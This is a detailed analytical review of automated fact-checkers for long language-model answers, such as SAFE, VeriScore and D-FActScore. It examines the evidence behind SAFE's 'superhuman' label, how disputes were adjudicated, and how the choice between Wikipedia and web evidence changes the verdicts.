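Song and colleagues looked at 40 claims that VeriScore had rejected and found that the search results directly contradicted none of them. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. The claim could be true, but the snippets contained too little background for a model to infer it. Song and colleagues concede that a rejection by VeriScore does not show whether the model that wrote the answer invented the claim.

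A third verdict could separate these cases from real errors. Song and colleagues tried this, but models did worse with three options than with two. In VERIFY, the model first summarises the relevant evidence, then considers how it relates to the claim, and only then chooses between "supported", "unsupported" and "undecidable". Of the models that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the smallest share of unsupported claims but the largest share of undecidable ones, mainly because it often used adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known", and this style was one reason its factual precision fell.

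Unlike VERIFY, Factcheck-GPT relies on the model's own knowledge when the search finds nothing. Judged against Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' human labels, it was generally more accurate than VERIFY, and 84.6% of the claims it accepted were factual, compared with 75.1% for VERIFY. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the gap to VERIFY's caution, but this explanation seems incomplete because a cautious checker would normally be right more often about the claims it accepts. They object more convincingly that the model's memory may be out of date and gives readers no source to inspect. VERIFY's scores for whole answers also matched the human scores more closely than Factcheck-GPT's did.

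### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is factual precision, which a model can raise by writing less. VeriScore therefore uses a measure that SAFE's developers introduced. If an answer contains $|C|$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

$K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to that type of question, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.71, and one with five claims, all supported, scores 0.32. Scoring coverage prevents a model from doing well by writing a single safe sentence, but it also penalises short answers when they are sufficient.

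Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted to find questions that provoke errors, so their score rises with the number of failures:

$$H = \frac{|US| + \alpha\,|UD|}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

$US$ is the set of unsupported claims, $UD$ the undecidable ones and $V$ all the verifiable ones. $\alpha$ is 0.5, so an undecidable claim counts as half an error. Because of the square root, adding correct claims to an answer offsets its errors less than it would in a simple error rate. An answer with 16 verifiable claims, two of them unsupported and four undecidable, scores 1. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores 2.

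The choice of checker can matter more than the choice of model. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues applied four checkers to the same models' answers to questions on which strong models had made many errors. The figures are factual precision in percent.

| Model | FActScore | SAFE | VERIFY | Factcheck-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 67.4 | 75.7 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 84.1 |
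| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 64.8 | 68.6 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o's score varies by 30 points across the checkers, while the models differ by at most about 7 points under any one checker. FActScore narrowly ranks Llama 3.1 70B first, while the other checkers rank GPT-4o first. Part of the variation comes from differences in how the checkers split the answers, and part from the evidence and the verdicts.

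### Two men called Dick Hanley

All these scores count verdicts on separate claims, on the assumption that a paragraph made of true claims is itself true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a counterexample when they asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model described a swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages for two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Every claim in the paragraph matches one page or the other, so its factual precision is 100%, even though the paragraph describes no real person.

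Rewriting the claim would not necessarily catch this error. If a model replaces "he" with "Dick Hanley", the claim becomes "Dick Hanley died on December 16, 1970", which is true of the football figure. The claim would be false only if the model also specified that it was about the swimmer. Searching separately for each claim makes the error even harder to catch, because the search tends to return the page that matches that claim, whichever man it describes.

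Chiang and Lee changed the scoring to deal with this. Their measure, D-FActScore, first puts claims in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they concerned the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks all the group's claims against that page alone. With $A_y$ for the claims in answer $y$, $A_{y,i}$ for the claims in group $i$ and $C_i^*$ for the page matched to that group,

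$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i^* \text{ supports } a\,].$$

A reader would take the Hanley paragraph to be about one man, so its claims form one group. If the swimmer's page is the best match for that group, the date of death fails the check. Another paragraph combined the birth and writings of the explorer John Hemming with the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. That paragraph scored 100% on the original measure and 71% on the new one.

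To see how often models do this, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists as ambiguous, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages about a name and asked for a biography. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways, and an automated version of the method scored the same biographies. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Human, claim by claim | Human, grouped by person | Automated, claim by claim | Automated, grouped by person |
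|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

Grouping reverses the order of the two weaker models, Llama and Tulu, in the human scores. Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully than Tulu, which helped it when annotators judged claims one at a time, but it was worse at distinguishing between people. Llama's biographies read as if they were about one person but contained facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT's biographies covered 2.3 people on average and usually made clear that they were different people.

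The automated version ranks the models correctly but understates how much grouping lowers their scores. For Llama, grouping lowered the human score by 16.4 points and the automated score by only 8.9. The automated version split the paragraphs into about the right number of biographies, so the smaller drop probably comes from later steps, such as a model accepting too many claims. The drops in the human scores don't show how far scores would fall in ordinary use, because Chiang and Lee chose names that are easily confused and often supplied passages about several people with the same name.

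D-FActScore is easiest to apply when each person has a single page, as on Wikipedia. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages are about the same person, for example by matching a LinkedIn profile to a list of academic papers. D-FActScore also misses false connections between true claims. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, and D-FActScore would accept them without checking the "because".

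## The 2024 comparison and what its adjudication shows

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later work on long answers still uses SAFE. The case for trusting it began with an experiment published in March 2024 by its developers at Google DeepMind and partner universities. They ran SAFE on claims that people had already labelled, then examined 100 of the cases where SAFE and the human labels disagreed. SAFE was right in 76. The developers called this performance "superhuman", which started an argument about which humans they meant.

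### Whose labels, and who settled the disputes

The technology news site The Decoder reported that the comparison covered 16,011 claims and took its human verdicts from an earlier dataset. That dataset was the 2023 biographies that the Upwork freelancers had checked. The Decoder gave the human cost as $4 an answer, which matches what Min and colleagues paid for each biography.

SAFE used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as its language model. It agreed with the freelancers on 72% of the claims, or about 11,500, and disagreed on roughly 4,500. Researchers with full internet access, probably from the team that built SAFE, decided which verdict was correct in a sample of 100 disagreements. SAFE was right in about 76 of these and the freelancers in 19, according to The Decoder, so neither was right in about five. That can happen because the freelancers could also mark a claim Irrelevant.

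The comparison matches verdicts claim by claim, so it tests how well SAFE searches and judges, but not how well it splits an answer into claims.

DailyAI, another news site, concluded that language models are "better and cheaper fact-checkers than humans are". Getting from 76 disputed claims to that sentence takes five premises:

1. SAFE and the freelancers answered the same question.
2. The adjudicators were right about the disputed claims.
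3. The 100 sampled disagreements resemble the other 4,400.
4. The freelancers stand for human fact-checkers.
5. The result carries over to other kinds of answer.

The freelancers could accept only claims that Wikipedia supported, while SAFE and the adjudicators could use the whole web. A freelancer who correctly rejected a claim because Wikipedia omits it could therefore lose the dispute. This difference casts doubt on the premise that they were all answering the same question.

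### The arithmetic of the gap

Suppose for now that the adjudicators were right. Write $d$ for the share of claims in dispute, $s$ and $h$ for the shares of those disputes that SAFE and the humans won, and $a$ for the accuracy of the verdicts on which they agreed. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{SAFE}} = (1-d)\,a + d\,s, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{human}} = (1-d)\,a + d\,h.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $a$. With only two possible verdicts, whoever loses a dispute hands it to the other side, so $h = 1 - s$ and

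$$\text{Acc}_{\text{SAFE}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{human}} = d\,(s-h) = 0.28 \times (0.76 - 0.24) \approx 0.15.$$

Using 19% for the humans, as The Decoder reports, raises the gap to 16 points. Either way it does not depend on how many of the agreed verdicts were right, but the accuracy of each checker does:

| Agreed verdicts that were right | SAFE's accuracy | Freelancers' accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
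| 100% | 93% | 79% | 15 points |
| 90% | 86% | 72% | 15 points |
| 80% | 79% | 64% | 15 points |

SAFE is 93% accurate only if all 11,500 verdicts on which it agreed with the crowd annotators were right. If 90% of them were, it is 86% accurate.

A sample of 100 also leaves some room for chance. The standard error of 76 out of 100 is $\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.24 / 100}$, about 4.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 67% to 84%. That puts the gap between SAFE and the annotators at about 10 to 19 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain SAFE's win, provided the developers drew the 100 claims at random. A sample that leaned towards PerplexityAI's biographies, for instance, would contain more disagreements about irrelevant passages and fewer about facts.

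### Errors that no dispute reveals

Adjudicating only the disputed claims could raise SAFE's score but not lower it. When the freelancers' labels are the standard, SAFE scores 72%, and every disputed claim already counts as a SAFE error. Adjudication can turn some of these errors into correct verdicts, which could raise the score to as much as 93%. The score could have fallen only if the claims on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed had also been reviewed.

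Adjudicators never saw errors that SAFE and a freelancer shared. SAFE and the freelancers both judged claims one at a time, so both would accept every sentence of the Dick Hanley biography even though it merged two men. Both could also reject a true detail that appears only on an unexpected page, like Zamfir Arbore's work for *Românul*. Google often returns Wikipedia pages, so SAFE sometimes read the same text as the freelancers.

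None of the press accounts mentions a check of the claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, though checking 100 of them would have taken no more work than checking the 100 disputes. If ten of those 100 verdicts had been wrong, the developers could have estimated an error rate of 5% to 18% among agreed verdicts and an overall accuracy of roughly 80% to 90% for SAFE.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used the same shortcut to test existing labels of whether a text was consistent with a source passage. The researchers compared each label with the judgments of four language models, each run with four different prompts. They accepted the label as correct where the models agreed with it, and two of them re-judged only the disputed examples. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Those rates are minimums for the examples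 they tested, since nobody re-judged a wrong label that the models agreed with.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, made shared errors less likely by flagging an example if any one of four models disputed its label. A wrong label went unflagged only if all four models made the same mistake as the person who wrote it. But three language-model judges then discarded disputes in which the model's reasoning looked flawed, which removed about half the flagged examples before any person saw them. If the judges threw out a correct objection because the model had argued it badly, the wrong label remained.

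### How far to trust an adjudicator

Seo and colleagues show how often disagreements between models and human labels have no clear right answer. They gathered 1,749 statements from 14 collections, each paired with a document, and the task was to decide whether the document supported the statement. After filtering, 344 disagreements remained. Five of the researchers reviewed them, two to each case, and spent about four minutes per case. They judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in the case was debatable.

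In the first round the two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the cases. After another look at 171 of them, the researchers settled on these totals:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |

The judges sided with the models in 63% of the disputes that had a winner, after removing the models' worst arguments. Nearly half of all disputes had no winner. In one, the statement used the name Red Devils for a football team, and the document used United. A model accepted the statement because both names refer to Manchester United, but an annotator who didn't know this would reasonably have rejected it.

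SAFE's adjudicators gave 95 of their 100 cases to one side or the other. That is surprisingly decisive, since many of the freelancers' own disagreements were over debatable claims. The effect on the result depends on how the adjudicators split the debatable cases. If they split them in the same proportion as the clear ones, the measured size of SAFE's advantage is about right. In the worst case for SAFE, 46 of the 100 cases were ambiguous, as in Seo and colleagues' data, and the adjudicators gave all of them to SAFE. SAFE would then have won the clear cases by only 30 to 19, and its lead in accuracy would shrink from 16 points to about 3. The true lead is probably well between these figures, but the count of wins isn't enough to determine it.

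What adjudicators are shown can also affect their judgments. Nahum and colleagues shuffled their disputed examples and hid both the original label and the models' verdict. Two experts scored every example independently, then discussed their disagreements. Seo and colleagues instead asked reviewers to assess a model's written reasoning, so the reviewers started from the model's argument. A fluent argument can persuade a reader of a doubtful verdict, and an adjudicator who knows which verdict came from their own system may want it to be right. The press accounts do not mention whether SAFE's adjudicators worked blind.

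The models did less well in Nahum and colleagues' blind adjudication. They report how often the models disagreed with a label and how often the label proved wrong. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of disagreements in which the models were right. Each row is based on 160 examples.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels that proved wrong | Disputes the models won |
|---|---|---|---|
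| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Across all four datasets the models won 46% of the disputes, so the existing labels were slightly more accurate than the models. Some of the labels were careless. One annotator had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a passage that introduces Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016. SAFE's 76% win rate looks high beside the 46% here. The tasks differ, since the models in this study read a supplied passage and did no searching, but the result gives no reason to expect a language model to win three quarters of its disputes with people in general.

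### The dispute over "superhuman"

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims, objected on Twitter that "superhuman" here might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". Calling SAFE superhuman, he wrote, was "like saying that 1985 chess software was superhuman". The news site VentureBeat reported his remarks and agreed, adding that a real test would need expert fact-checkers and details of the raters' qualifications, pay and procedure. Yu (2024) repeated the objection on March 29, 2024, in *Google's DeepMind unveils 'superhuman' AI fact-checker, 'SAFE'*.

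Min and colleagues had already published much of that detail. At about 15 seconds a claim, the freelancers were more rushed than underpaid.

A practical reply to Marcus is that a developer who needs verdicts on thousands of answers will not hire professional fact-checkers for all of them. The alternative to SAFE is the kind of crowd worker who labelled the biographies, so crowd workers are the right comparison for that developer. This is a good argument for using SAFE in that job, but it doesn't justify the word "superhuman", which most readers will take as a comparison with people at their best.

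The freelancers' agreement with each other suggests that they were not simply worse at the job, as both positions assume. If the adjudicators were right, the freelancers were wrong on at least 21% of claims. Two people who each erred that often, independently, would agree only about 66% of the time when choosing between two labels. The freelancers agreed on about 91% of claims. For both the 21% error rate and the 91% agreement rate to hold, two freelancers would have to be wrong together on about 17% of claims, and each wrong alone on only 4% or 5%. A second freelancer would then repeat roughly four fifths of the first one's errors.

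Fatigue and haste tend to cause scattered mistakes, so they cannot easily explain such a pattern. A shared cause fits better, such as the rule that limited everyone to Wikipedia, or a strict reading of "supported" that the adjudicators did not use. The estimate is rough, because few biographies had two labellers and the third label makes the calculation less exact. But it suggests that the adjudicators might also have sided with SAFE in many of the same disputes if a professional fact-checker had worked under the same instructions.

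According to The Decoder, the developers give a different explanation, that SAFE retrieves information systematically while people often rely on memory or subjective judgement. This does not fit these annotators very well, since they had to support every claim they accepted with Wikipedia.

### When the people have time

Fan and colleagues give a better idea of how SAFE compares with people who take their time. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and it requires models to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, a checker gives each claim a reference verdict, on whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and a content verdict, on whether the source supports what the answer attributes to it.

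To test their own automated judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract and check the claims in ten answers to research questions. The answers contained just over 120 claims, and the work took about ten hours because the postgraduates had to understand the papers before judging the claims. If each needed the full ten hours, they spent about five minutes on each claim, twenty times as long as the freelancers had. The researchers then compared three automated judges with the postgraduates' consensus.

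| Pair compared | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One postgraduate and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge and the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On references, all three judges agreed with the consensus at least as often as the postgraduates agreed with each other. On content they did worse, and SAFE did worst. The judges' and postgraduates' agreement rates are not quite comparable, since a consensus of two people should contain fewer slips than one person's verdicts. The sample is also small, so the six-point difference between SAFE and the new judge amounts to about seven claims. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, and nobody adjudicated these disagreements to count how often each side was right, though Fan and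 colleagues read through them to find the causes.

Most of the human disagreements over references came from vague citations. When a citation had only an author and a year, one postgraduate would pick a plausible paper and the other would decide that it did not fit. Some were lapses, where one postgraduate failed to check a detail, such as a date or page number, that the other had checked. Disagreements over content were mostly about strictness. One postgraduate wanted the source to use the claim's own terminology, while the other accepted the same idea in different words.

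The automated judge also had trouble deciding how strict to be. One answer said that the psychologist Carol Dweck's 2006 book advises responding to a student's struggle with guiding questions, and it gave sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the sample questions are not in the book. OpenAI's model and the postgraduates accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's advice.

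In another case, the judge rejected a reference to a 1992 physics-education article because the citation gave the last page as 644 and the publisher's record gave it as 645. The human annotators accepted the reference. Fan and colleagues count this as the judge's failure because the human labels are their standard. Yet the instructions they publish for their judge on legal claims, which they describe as similar to those for research questions, allow no partial credit for a wrong detail. If the same rule applied here, the judge followed it and the annotators didn't, so a study that used the written rule as its standard would count the judge as correct.

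About half of the cases where SAFE was wrong and the new judge was right came from SAFE's reliance on short extracts from search results. For example, SAFE answered that a 2016 review of leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, did not discuss a particular rare decay. The review does discuss it, but SAFE had found only extracts describing the review in general terms. The Antonio Gasalla error that Zhao and colleagues describe had the same cause, so the weakness affects biographies too. It probably causes more errors in research, where the decisive sentence is often deep inside a PDF.

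Fan and colleagues also adjudicated differences over which claims the answers contained. Their extractor found 128 claims, 120 of which both postgraduates had also found. Seven of the other eight were valid, and both postgraduates had missed three of those seven. The developers were again judging their own system, but it is easier to settle whether a sentence contains a citable claim than whether a paper supports that claim.

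In a looser test on law, one person looked at 100 of the judge's verdicts and said whether they agreed with each. They agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. Seeing the judge's verdict first probably raised both figures. Even so, the person caught the judge accepting a claim that a trademark ruling about the name "Fish-Fri" set out a general rule on puns, when the opinion contains no such rule.

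### Beyond biographies

SAFE's developers tested it on biographies, then used it to rank 13 language models on LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions about 38 topics. Relying on that ranking requires evidence that SAFE's advantage over crowd annotators on biographies extends to LongFact. Two later comparisons provide relevant evidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a comparison with the same design as the 2024 one, but from a different developer, with a later model and much more varied answers. A language model with web access looked for errors in answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and people independently checked the claims that this grader had extracted. The grader and the people agreed on 75% of the claims, close to SAFE's 72%. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and, as in the 2024 comparison, the result favored the model. It reports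 that its grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans".

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI judged its own grader, and it published neither a count of the disagreements it inspected nor a description of the human checkers and their instructions. Finding more real errors also doesn't establish that the grader is more accurate, since a grader that rejects claims freely will catch more errors but also reject more true statements. The grader and the humans disagreed on a quarter of the claims, so the gap in accuracy could be anything up to 25 points in the grader's favour, and nobody outside the company can narrow it down without the counts.

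Findeis and colleagues used answers to LongFact questions with planted errors, so they needed no adjudicator. The human annotators picked the intended answer 77% of the time, excluding ties. Automated annotators with a search tool based on SAFE picked it about 80% or 81% of the time. Their lead over the human annotators was three or four points, or eight or nine if each tie counts as half correct. Both leads are smaller than the 15 points in the 2024 comparison.

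GPT-4o could also score well without searching. With a one-line instruction to pick the better answer, it was right 63% of the time, and longer instructions that had it write its own answer first raised this to 78%. Adding the search tool raised it only to 80%. Even here the reference labels are not perfect, since the supposedly clean answer also came from a language model and could contain mistakes that nobody planted. An annotator who noticed one of those and chose the other answer would be marked wrong.

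## Supported by Wikipedia and supported by the web

Adjudicators sided with SAFE in 76 of 100 disagreements with the freelancers, but the freelancers could use only English Wikipedia, while SAFE and the adjudicators could use the web. Min and colleagues deliberately had the freelancers check claims against one source. In their view, statements should be judged against a source their readers trust, so the same claim can be supported by one source and not by another. An annotator limited to Wikipedia and a model searching the web can therefore disagree without either having made a mistake.

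### Four kinds of disagreement

Disagreements of this sort have at least four causes, and only some of them involve an error.

| Cause | Claim | On Wikipedia | On the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but absent from Wikipedia | Hibo Wardere published the memoir *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today* | No mention | Google Books has it |
| On another Wikipedia page | Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* (from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty) | On the film's page, not on Flaherty's | Easy to find |
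| Contradicted by a weak web source | *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations | The film's page confirms it | A search extract seems to give 50 |
| Really misjudged | Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays | His page describes his stage career | SAFE's extracts left it out |

Both verdicts in the Wardere case are correct, because a freelancer who rejected the claim followed the instructions and a model that accepted it had found the book. An adjudicator with access to the whole web would still rule for the model and count the freelancer's verdict as an error.

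Whether rejecting the Flaherty claim is a mistake depends on how much of Wikipedia the checker could read. The FActScore estimator reads only Flaherty's page, so its rejection fits the evidence it had. The freelancers could follow links through the encyclopedia's several million pages, so the same rejection from one of them would be an error. Min and colleagues treat such a rejection as an error in the similar case of Zamfir Arbore's job at *Românul*.

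The closest published example of a weak web source is SAFE's error about *City of God*. The film database IMDb was correct, but Google's extract from it joined a total for all awards to a heading about the Academy Awards, and SAFE read the two as one statement. A freelancer reading Wikipedia would not have seen that line. A page that was itself wrong would cause the same kind of error and be harder to catch, because anyone who opened it would find the same mistake.

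SAFE was wrong about Gasalla whether the test was support from Wikipedia or support from the web, because the answer was available in both. It had never read the relevant paragraphs. A model can also have the right passage and still give the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The checker retrieved the Wikipedia sentence that says the opposite, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. A program that looks for inconsistent replies found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only the final label would probably have blamed the search.

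Such cases were common in their tests. In one condition, the checker searched small collections built from passages that human annotators had picked out as evidence. It still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and the model had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. The model itself declined to decide in 15 of the 33, and the program overturned the model's definite verdict in the other 18.

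### Thirty claims about little-known people

Min and colleagues checked how often gaps in Wikipedia made a true claim look unsupported. They took 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of people in their two rarest categories and searched the web for each one. Three of the 30 (10%) had support, including the one about Wardere's memoir. This sample was separate from the 30 PerplexityAI claims they checked for annotators' mistakes, where they also found three.

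They concluded that Wikipedia contains most of the important information available elsewhere. Their sample is consistent with that but far too small to give a reliable rate. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 30 runs from about 2% to 27%. Estimating a 10% rate to within three points would take almost 400 claims.

The choice of sample also makes the rate less certain. Obscure people tend to have short Wikipedia pages that omit more true details, so the share of rejected claims that are true could be lower for famous people. But models also invent more about obscure people, which would lower the share for them. The sample had no claims from PerplexityAI, which copied text from the web and so may have included more true details that Wikipedia lacks. The researchers may also have missed evidence, since not every book or local newspaper is searchable.

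The difference to ChatGPT's overall score is modest unless the true rate is near the top of the interval. The freelancers rejected about 32% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. If a tenth of those were true, its factual precision would rise from 58.3% to about 61.5%. If 27% were true, it would rise to about 67%.

### The same model with two evidence bases

The effect was much bigger in a larger test. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write biographies and checked each claim twice with VeriScore's verifier, first against ten web search results and then against passages from the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Factual precision was 35.1% with the web and 14.0% with Wikipedia.

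The two verdicts matched on 73% of claims. The published averages are enough to work out roughly how the 28 or so claims in a biography divided:

| | Wikipedia article supports the claim | Wikipedia article does not |
|---|---|---|
| Web results support the claim | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Web results do not | 0.5 | 15.1 |

Changing only the evidence produced disagreement on 27% of claims, almost the same as the 28% on which SAFE and the freelancers disagreed in 2024. This does not establish that the evidence base explains the whole 2024 result, because the verifier had much less of Wikipedia than the freelancers did. It saw only 25-word passages from the subject's own article, selected by keyword search. It would have rejected the Flaherty claim and any other claim whose evidence was on a different page. Some of the seven claims that only the web supported would probably have passed if the verifier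 had been able to search the rest of Wikipedia.

The verifier also made mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, 200 of them from biographies, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged the web evidence and the Wikipedia evidence separately. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the verifier's acceptances on web evidence but only 65% of its rejections. On Wikipedia evidence, they confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these rates can't be applied directly to the table, but they show that part of the 27% came from the verifier's misreading.

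Conversely, the verifier accepted only half a claim per biography on Wikipedia evidence but not on web evidence. Any claim that a weak web page wrongly contradicted would fall in that group, so such errors affected at most about 2% of claims in these biographies. False claims that a weak page confirmed would be among the seven per biography accepted only on web evidence, and nothing in the data separates them from true claims that Wikipedia omits.

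The source of evidence can also change which model looks better. Amatya and colleagues scored five other versions of the model, each trained with a different method meant to make it more accurate. Two scored lower than the original with web evidence but higher with Wikipedia, where only one of them was significantly better.

### Wikipedia first, web second

Zhao and colleagues compared automated checkers with people who could use any website. They sampled 18 biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which contained 786 claims. Three university students, paid $15 an hour, independently labelled every claim as supported or unsupported. The students first had 40 minutes of training and labelled 50 practice claims, which the researchers reviewed to clarify the criteria. They could mark a claim as supported if reliable sources strongly implied it without stating it, and were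 asked for a link when the evidence came from outside Wikipedia and the top Google results.

The work took about ten hours. If each student worked that whole time, they spent about 46 seconds per claim, considerably longer than the freelancers had. All three students agreed on 685 claims (87%), with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77. The majority verdict became the reference label.

| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with the majority | Claims matched |
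|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore estimator | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | 550 |
| SAFE | Extracts from five Google searches | 84.48% | 664 |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if that fails | 89.31% | 702 |

With two labels, a kappa of 0.77 and unanimity on 87% of claims imply that the students marked about 76% of claims as supported. A checker that accepted every claim would therefore have agreed with them on the same share, more often than the FActScore estimator did. SAFE beats this baseline by about 8 points and BAFE by about 13.

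Zhao and colleagues attribute the estimator's low score mainly to its reliance on a single page. They say BAFE outperforms SAFE because a Wikipedia page gives a connected account of a life, while search extracts often lack context, and because SAFE's repeated searches add little except distraction.

Both reasons are plausible, but BAFE's structure also helped, since it checks claims that fail on Wikipedia again on Google. This also gives false claims a second chance to pass, but three quarters of the claims in this sample were supported, so the leniency caused few errors. BAFE's advantage might be smaller on a set like InstructGPT's biographies, where the freelancers accepted only 42% of claims. The students' instructions may have helped too, since they named Wikipedia and Google search results, the two sources BAFE uses, as examples of reliable sources.

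These percentages measure agreement with people. Nobody adjudicated the 122 claims on which SAFE and the students' majority differed, and SAFE may have been right about some of them. The 2024 result, in which SAFE was usually judged correct when it disagreed with people, casts some doubt on using human labels as the standard here. But the students' labels may be more reliable than the freelancers' were, because the students had the web, more time and a majority vote to cancel individual mistakes.

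The students' labels still involved judgment. The researchers reviewed 50 claims on which the students disagreed and attributed only 24% of the disagreements to mistakes. Most of the others came from differences in interpretation or strictness. One claim was that *City of Men* is a TV series, which is true, but a film has the same title. Another was that Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt", and the students differed on whether articles about his defence of the country were enough to support it.

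SAFE agreed with the freelancers on 72% of claims and with the students on 84%. The freelancers' restriction to Wikipedia would explain the rise if it had caused many of the original disagreements. The rise could also have come from the newer models that wrote the biographies, the absence of an "Irrelevant" label or the students' extra time.

### The case for each evidence base

Everyone who checks a claim against a fixed corpus reads the same pages. Annotators who disagree can point to a sentence, and another team can repeat the check years later from a saved copy. Web search results change, so verdicts based on them are harder to reproduce. People may also find a single article easier to judge. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the two researchers agreed on 82% of claims when reading Wikipedia passages (kappa 0.64) and on 78% when reading web results (kappa 0.50), though they labelled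 fewer claims with Wikipedia evidence.

Even a fixed corpus can contradict itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from a saved copy of English Wikipedia. Their automated search tool flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and manual checks confirmed 23. They estimate a rate of 3.3% (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%) and call it a minimum because the tool may have missed some. In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, more than half were about numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. Biographies contain many dates, so two careful annotators could open different pages and reach opposite verdicts.

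Wikipedia's own sources are another weak point. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* examined 1,485 articles about people, including everyone in the 2023 biography study. It found that about 27% of the main-text claims citing publicly accessible online sources were not supported by those sources. A language model made these judgments after a small trial comparing it with human annotators. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and some of these may rest on books or paywalled articles. But a Wikipedia-only checker would still credit a model for repeating one, even if a reader who followed the citation would find no support for it.

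The main argument for the open web is coverage. In the test by Amatya and colleagues, web results supported 12 claims per biography, and the subject's Wikipedia article supported only five of those. The web is also the better choice if the aim is to tell a reader whether a claim is true, because Wikipedia can omit true details, as it did with Wardere's memoir.

That coverage requires deciding which pages to trust. The audit's 97% figure doesn't account for page reliability, because the researchers judged only whether a search result stated the claim. Some newer checkers have rules for this. *OpenFC* (2026), which searches the open web, gives one verdict when credible sources disagree and another when reliable evidence can't be found, and its instructions include a cut-off date for evidence. Niwa and colleagues approved a list of sources in advance for their Japanese benchmark, which is a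 compromise between a single encyclopedia and the whole web.

A saved copy of Wikipedia is probably good enough for ranking models on well-documented people, provided the checker can search all of it. Its gaps matter more in a comparison of two checkers where only one is limited to that copy.

### How much of the 2024 gap came from the evidence

SAFE and the freelancers used different evidence, which probably inflated SAFE's lead. The 30-claim check gives a rough idea of how much. Going by the published label shares, the freelancers rejected about 27% of all claims as unsupported, or about 4,400 of the 16,011. If the web supported a tenth of those and SAFE accepted them all, they would account for 440 of the roughly 3,400 disputes that SAFE would have won across the whole dataset.

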